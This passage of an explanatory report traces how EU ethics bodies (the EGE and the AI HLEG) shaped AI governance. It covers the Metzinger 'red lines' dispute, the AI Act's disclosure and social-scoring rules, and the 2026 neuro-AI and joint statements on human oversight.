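Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, helped write the Guidelines as a member of the AI HLEG and was also one of their harshest critics. His op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, which appeared the same week, accused the EU of ethical whitewashing. He later explained the term in a speech to university leaders, which Times Higher Education reported, as companies that "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation.

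Metzinger's main evidence concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert from the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting them, and their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Metzinger said that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair and a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and that members from industry then insisted on deleting the term "red lines". The final text calls these uses "critical concerns". Metzinger and other members also described the negotiations to journalists for AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*.

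Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on their subject. He considered the term "trustworthy AI" nonsense because he thought only people can be trustworthy. His objection resembles the EGE's complaint about calling machines 'autonomous'. When commenters raised a similar objection, the AI HLEG explained that trustworthiness covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself.

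In response to the general charge, Smuha said that the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups cannot make binding rules anyway, so critics should complain to the Commission. She also pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had announced a halt to new ones. In June 2019 the same experts published policy recommendations that asked the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. They also asked it to consider mandatory traceability, auditing and checks before use for systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

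Smuha's reply answers the claim that the group offered ethics as a replacement for law, but it is less convincing on the red lines. She argues that adoption by consensus prevented any one interest from imposing its views, but consensus also lets a determined minority block a prohibition. She had reason to defend the process because she coordinated the group, and Metzinger had reason to resent losing the argument. The EU later passed a law that prohibits one of the practices on his list, which counts against the strongest version of his charge.

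### Two ideas that became law

The AI Act, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Two of its rules cover subjects the EGE raised in 2018.

Both the statement and the guidelines address whether people should be told when they are dealing with a machine. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies asked whether people have a right to know this and, on grounds of dignity, called for legal limits on deceiving them about it. In its December 2018 draft of the guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence made telling people a duty for those who develop or deploy AI systems. It gave a different reason, that whoever controls a covert AI system could manipulate people on an unprecedented scale. In April 2019, the experts put the duty under transparency and added that people should be able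 to choose a human instead where their fundamental rights require it.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. The Act does not include the general option of dealing with a human instead. Under the Act's timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

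The link between the statement and the guidelines is less direct on social scoring. The EGE likened the scoring systems that some countries were testing to caste systems, because they create "different kinds of people" where there are only people with different properties. It made this comparison in the discussion before its nine principles, which do not mention scoring. The AI HLEG was inconsistent in its draft. In the chapter on rights, it wrote that "citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". A few pages later, it said only that large-scale moral scoring endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate or lacks a legitimate purpose.

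The experts dropped the absolute sentence from the final Guidelines but extended the warning to private companies. Two months later, their policy recommendations called for a ban on mass-scale scoring. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. Article 5 of the final Act also covers companies. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A bank can still assess whether a customer is likely to repay a loan.

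The Act also refers to the Guidelines directly, in Recital 27. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains the law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own. Recital 27 cites the AI HLEG's seven requirements, which it calls non-binding principles, and states that they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct under the Act. It does not mention the EGE, so its only link to the 2018 statement is through the Guidelines.

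### Influence or parallel development?

These steps show that the EGE raised certain ideas before the AI HLEG and the legislators did, but not that the later texts contain those ideas because of the EGE.

The shared basis in fundamental rights is weak evidence that the statement shaped the guidelines. EU bodies routinely start from the Charter, and the Commission had told the new group to do so in its call. The Charter has chapters on dignity and solidarity and an article on environmental protection. Two committees applying it to AI would probably produce similar lists even if neither had read the other's.

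Committees outside the EU also produced similar lists. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published a survey of 84 sets of AI principles from around the world. According to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*, no principle appeared in all 84, but transparency was in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The presence of privacy or fairness in the Guidelines is therefore almost no evidence of the EGE's influence. Jobin and her colleagues also found that the documents interpreted the same principles differently, so the agreement was looser than the counts suggest.

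The rarer principles would be better evidence of the EGE's influence. In the same survey, sustainability appeared in 14 documents, dignity in 13 and solidarity in only six. All three are in the EGE's list and appear in some form in the Guidelines, but they are also the principles whose inclusion the Charter best explains. The EGE's most distinctive contributions were its argument that only people are autonomous, its call for public deliberation on the goals of AI, and the possible right not to be profiled or nudged. The Guidelines adopted none of these in the EGE's form.

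The two traced examples have other possible sources. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had proposed in 2016 that machines should have to identify themselves, and California passed a law in September 2018 against some undisclosed uses of bots. China had published its plan for a social credit system in 2014, and European newspapers had covered it widely. Members of the AI HLEG could have raised both subjects without the EGE. The reasoning for disclosure also changed from dignity to manipulation, which suggests that they did some of the thinking themselves.

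The evidence that the statement influenced the Guidelines is mainly procedural. The Commission told the experts to build on the statement, the statement's rapporteur presented it just before they chose their priorities, and their coordinator says they kept using it. The EGE therefore probably affected what the experts discussed, and perhaps how readily they accepted dignity and human control as starting points. Smuha describes the decision to base the Guidelines on fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground among 52 people with very different views. The Commission had already asked for that basis, but the EGE had given the experts a worked example.

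## Who has sat on the group since, and what has it said about AI?

Ten of the fifteen people who adopted the 2018 statement had left the EGE by early 2022. For several years the group wrote mainly about work, democracy and the environment. It returned to AI in autumn 2026, issuing two statements in ten weeks.

### The members after 2018

In January 2022 the Commission appointed 15 members for three years, drawn from law, the natural and social sciences, philosophy and ethics, according to EU Reporter's *New members of the European Group on Ethics* (2022). Five of them had signed the 2018 statement: Barbara Prainsack, Nils-Eric Sahlin, Herman Nys, Laura Palazzani and the rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven. Christiane Woopen was not reappointed. In April the members elected Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, as chair. The European Group on Ethics' *EGE Presentation*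 lists Sahlin and Maria do Céu Patrão Neves as vice-chairs.

Few of the new members specialised in AI. Van den Hoven still held his chair in the ethics of technology, and Migle Laukyte, a legal scholar in Barcelona, works on AI and digital rights. Others came from philosophy or research ethics. Paweł Łuków, for example, is dean of philosophy at the University of Warsaw and chairs the Polish Academy of Sciences' committee on ethics in science. The university's *Meeting Portfolio 34th Meeting of the National Ethics Councils* (2025) still lists him as a member of the group.

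Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reappointed Prainsack, then still chair, for three more years in February 2025, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics*. Sahlin was still vice-chair in November 2026. Both have served since 2017. The rules allow three terms, so this may be their last if the Commission counts the one under the old mandate.

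The group has also shrunk. When he was reappointed in 2022, Sahlin told Academia Europaea that it had 15 members, each from a different country. By February 2026 the Commission counted 11. The four empty seats weaken the case made by the group's defenders, who rely on its pluralism.

### Woopen and Germany's Data Ethics Commission

Woopen had taken on a second task while she chaired the EGE. From 2018 she was co-spokesperson of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of 16 experts advising the federal government, together with Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna. Its report of October 2019 proposed rules for algorithmic systems that become stricter as the potential for harm increases. It had five levels:

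1. Systems with little or no potential for harm need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm need measures such as transparency duties and checks after release.
3. Systems with regular or significant potential for harm may also need approval before anyone uses them.
4. Systems with serious potential for harm need closer supervision, which could include a live connection through which the authorities monitor them continuously.
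5. Systems with an untenable potential for harm should be banned in whole or in part.

The panel wanted the EU to put this approach into a regulation. Its scheme gave legislators a way to decide where strict rules are worth the burden they impose, which the EGE's nine principles had not done. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed 18 months later, also grades its rules by risk, but risk-based regulation was already common for medicines and machinery, so the Commission could have arrived at the idea without Woopen's panel. Woopen moved to the University of Bonn in 2021, where she heads a centre for the ethics of life.

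### The Ethics Advice Mechanism

The EGE is now one of three parts of the Ethics Advice Mechanism. A secretariat of Commission officials coordinates the work and keeps in touch with policymakers. The third part, SAEGE, is a project that the EU funds through its research programme, Horizon Europe. According to CORDIS, SAEGE supplies the group with literature reviews and expert consultations, sets up a network of other advisory bodies, and looks for ethical problems likely to arise later.

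After a request, the secretariat agrees on the exact question with colleagues, and SAEGE gathers the evidence. The EGE then drafts its recommendations and takes comments, after which the mechanism delivers the advice and tracks its effects.

Systematic literature reviews should help with one of the group's old weaknesses, its reliance on private hearings, because the views of invited speakers are less likely to dominate a review. But the Commission's call for the project, published by CORDIS, also asks for the reviews to include "evidence-based options and conclusions". The project's staff, who are not members of the EGE, would therefore have some influence over what the group recommends. This will matter less if the group often recommends options that the staff did not list.

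Sahlin described his view of the job at a webinar in November 2026, which the organisers summarise in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *From Ethical Analysis to Policy Impact*. He recommended a "humble Socratic approach", in which advisers admit what they do not know, state their value assumptions openly and begin by asking policymakers precisely what they need. Asking policymakers what they need is sensible if the aim is to be useful, but it worries critics such as Littoz-Monnet, who found that officials had used the group for their own purposes.

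### Work, democracy and the environment

The EGE's first long text after the statement was an opinion on the future of work, published in December 2018. The group treated automation's effects on jobs as something governments can shape, and it did not think retraining individual workers would be enough. The opinion continued the statement's concern for solidarity.

Von der Leyen requested the next major opinion on digital matters, *Democracy in the Digital Age*, which the EGE published on 21 June 2023. The University of Vienna describes the request as part of the Commission's efforts to protect democracy, against the background of a series of "populist and autocratic shifts". The EGE had wanted citizens to decide how to govern AI in 2018, and by 2023 the Commission was asking about the health of the democratic institutions they would need for that. A text on authoritarian populism followed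 in June 2024.

The group then turned to subjects further from computing. In December 2024 it gave advice on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, in February 2026 on a just green transition, and in June 2026 on valuing nature. It is also preparing advice on ultra-processed foods. Only the last two of the seven subjects it advised on between June 2023 and November 2026 were mainly about AI.

### What is neuro-AI?

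On 8 September 2026 the EGE published a statement on AI that works with data from the brain. Neurodata are recordings of activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system, made, for example, with electrodes on the scalp, a scanner or an implant. Neuro-AI systems use AI to interpret these recordings or to act on the brain in response.

Much of the interest is medical. Horizon Magazine's *The AI revolution reaching inside the brain* describes the work of Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University who wants doctors to have a computer model of each patient's brain. A surgeon could try out an operation on the model first. Some implants for Parkinson's disease already adjust their electrical pulses to the brain signals they record.

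The EGE was also thinking of brain foundation models. A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that a developer trains once on a broad collection of data and then adapts to many tasks. A brain foundation model learns from brain recordings from many people. The developer typically hides parts of each recording and trains the model to fill them in, so nobody has to label the data beforehand. The developer then needs only a much smaller set of labelled recordings to adapt the model to a particular job, such as detecting seizures or moving a cursor for a paralysed patient.

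### Why the EGE looked beyond privacy

Most earlier reports on neurotechnology dealt with privacy, mental integrity and consumer protection. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the EGE said it did not want to repeat them and focused instead on what it called neuro-AI infrastructures. These include the devices, data pipelines, models and cloud services, as well as the business practices and institutions that allow a company to collect neurodata continuously and reuse it.

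A hypothetical case shows why this might matter. Ten thousand people buy a headband that tracks their sleep and agree that the maker may use their recordings for research. The maker trains a model on the recordings, later adapts it to measure attention, and sells it to a haulage company, which uses it to decide which drivers get the long routes. If a buyer withdraws consent, it may be very hard to remove what the model learned from that person. The EGE wanted governments to ask who should own such a model, what else it may be used for, and whether an employer should have it at all. The drivers' rights over their own recordings do not settle those questions.

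The group also argued that neuro-AI differs fundamentally from conventional digital systems because it can potentially infer hidden mental states and influence them in a continuous loop, reading each response and adapting to it. It is doubtful that this difference is fundamental, since a video app also infers what holds a viewer's attention and adapts to it, and the EGE itself compared the potential of neuro-AI infrastructures to that of large language models. The better argument is that people usually have much less control over the signals their brains give off than over what they type or watch.

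The EGE acknowledged that many of the capabilities it discussed are unevenly developed, and it asked for rules in proportion to both present abilities and plausible future ones. This is more careful than its 2018 statement, which made definitive claims about what any possible machine could be.

### From principles to particular laws

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations, most of which resemble points in the 2018 statement.

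| Recommendation in September 2026 | Closest passage in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Define neurodata in EU data protection law, and strengthen the protection of neurodata and of what others infer from them | Obey data protection law, and use personal data only with informed consent |
| Develop brain foundation models and related infrastructures responsibly | Test systems strictly before release |
| Protect people against disproportionate control where someone uses neurodata, or inferences from them, in decisions with serious consequences | A possible right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged" |
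| Build European capacity to govern these infrastructures in the public interest | A warning that AI capabilities were gathering in private hands, with no specific remedy |
| Carry out a targeted fitness check of the EU rules that apply to neuro-AI | Investigate which existing laws could deal with AI, and whether new ones were necessary |

The first recommendation is the most concrete. The EU's data protection regulation gives special protection to health, genetic and biometric data, among other kinds, but does not name neurodata. A hospital's brain recording is clearly health data, but one from a gaming headset may not be. Including inferences also matters, because an employer would find the conclusion that a worker is tired or depressed far more useful than a raw brain recording.

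The third shows how the group's thinking has become more practical. The possible right in the 2018 statement had no exceptions, while the 2026 version forbids only disproportionate control in high-stakes situations. Legislators would still have to define what is disproportionate, but courts routinely apply proportionality tests.

A fitness check is a Commission review of whether several laws on the same subject work together. Neuro-AI falls under the rules on data protection, medical devices, consumer protection and AI, so gaps and overlaps are likely. The EGE was repeating its 2018 request, this time for a much narrower field, so officials would have a task they could finish.

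The fourth recommendation is the most open to dispute. The EGE connected it with European technological sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign suppliers. Public bodies may be better placed than a headset company to decide what a brain model should be used for. But they can also misuse it, and a person whose mental state is being monitored has no obvious reason to prefer a government to a firm. Public control would need limits on how the state may use the data.

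### The joint statement of November 2026

The EGE's most general text on AI since 2018 is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which appeared on 16 November 2026. The EGE wrote it with the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, the scientists who advise the Commission on evidence for policy. The two groups argue that AI is exceptional in its speed and reach and that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice".

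They advise the EU to enforce the AI Act and its other rules, and not to weaken them under outside pressure. They say lower-risk uses may advance quickly, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that make them, and to maintain a safety system that includes continuous monitoring, incident reports and lessons from near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

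In its 2018 statement the EGE asked whether Europe needed new laws for AI, and now it was defending the laws Europe had passed. Reversibility is a useful addition to the usual discussion of risk. A shop can switch off a bad recommendation program in a minute, but switching off a program that has paid out money or deleted records does not undo the payments or deletions. The demand for independent evaluation is harder to meet, because evaluators need access to closely guarded models, and many of the companies that guard them are outside the EU.

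The EGE put quotation marks around 'autonomous' in 2018, but the joint statement describes AI systems as increasingly "operationally autonomous" without them. The adverb distances the word somewhat from its philosophical sense, so the advisers can discuss what machines do unsupervised without first arguing about what machines are.

The meaning of human control is no clearer than before. The two groups call for "meaningful human oversight" and the protection of human agency, and DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency they mean. DG Humana, a small American nonprofit, imagines a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of two hundred applicants. She can move any name, but she has twelve seconds for each and cannot see what the ranking left out. The applicants cannot reach her. DG Humana had read only the abstract and the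 Commission's news page, so the paper questions the wording more than it criticizes the whole text. The question is still a good one, because an official could satisfy a demand for human oversight by appointing the clerk and leave the applicants no better off.

The Commission's public reactions to the later texts give little indication of what it will do. According to DG Humana, the Commission's news page described a joint statement by the two groups as an unusual step. The University of Vienna reported that von der Leyen reappointed Prainsack in recognition of work that included "a significant number of important EGE opinions and statements". Neither reaction commits the Commission to any of the recommendations.
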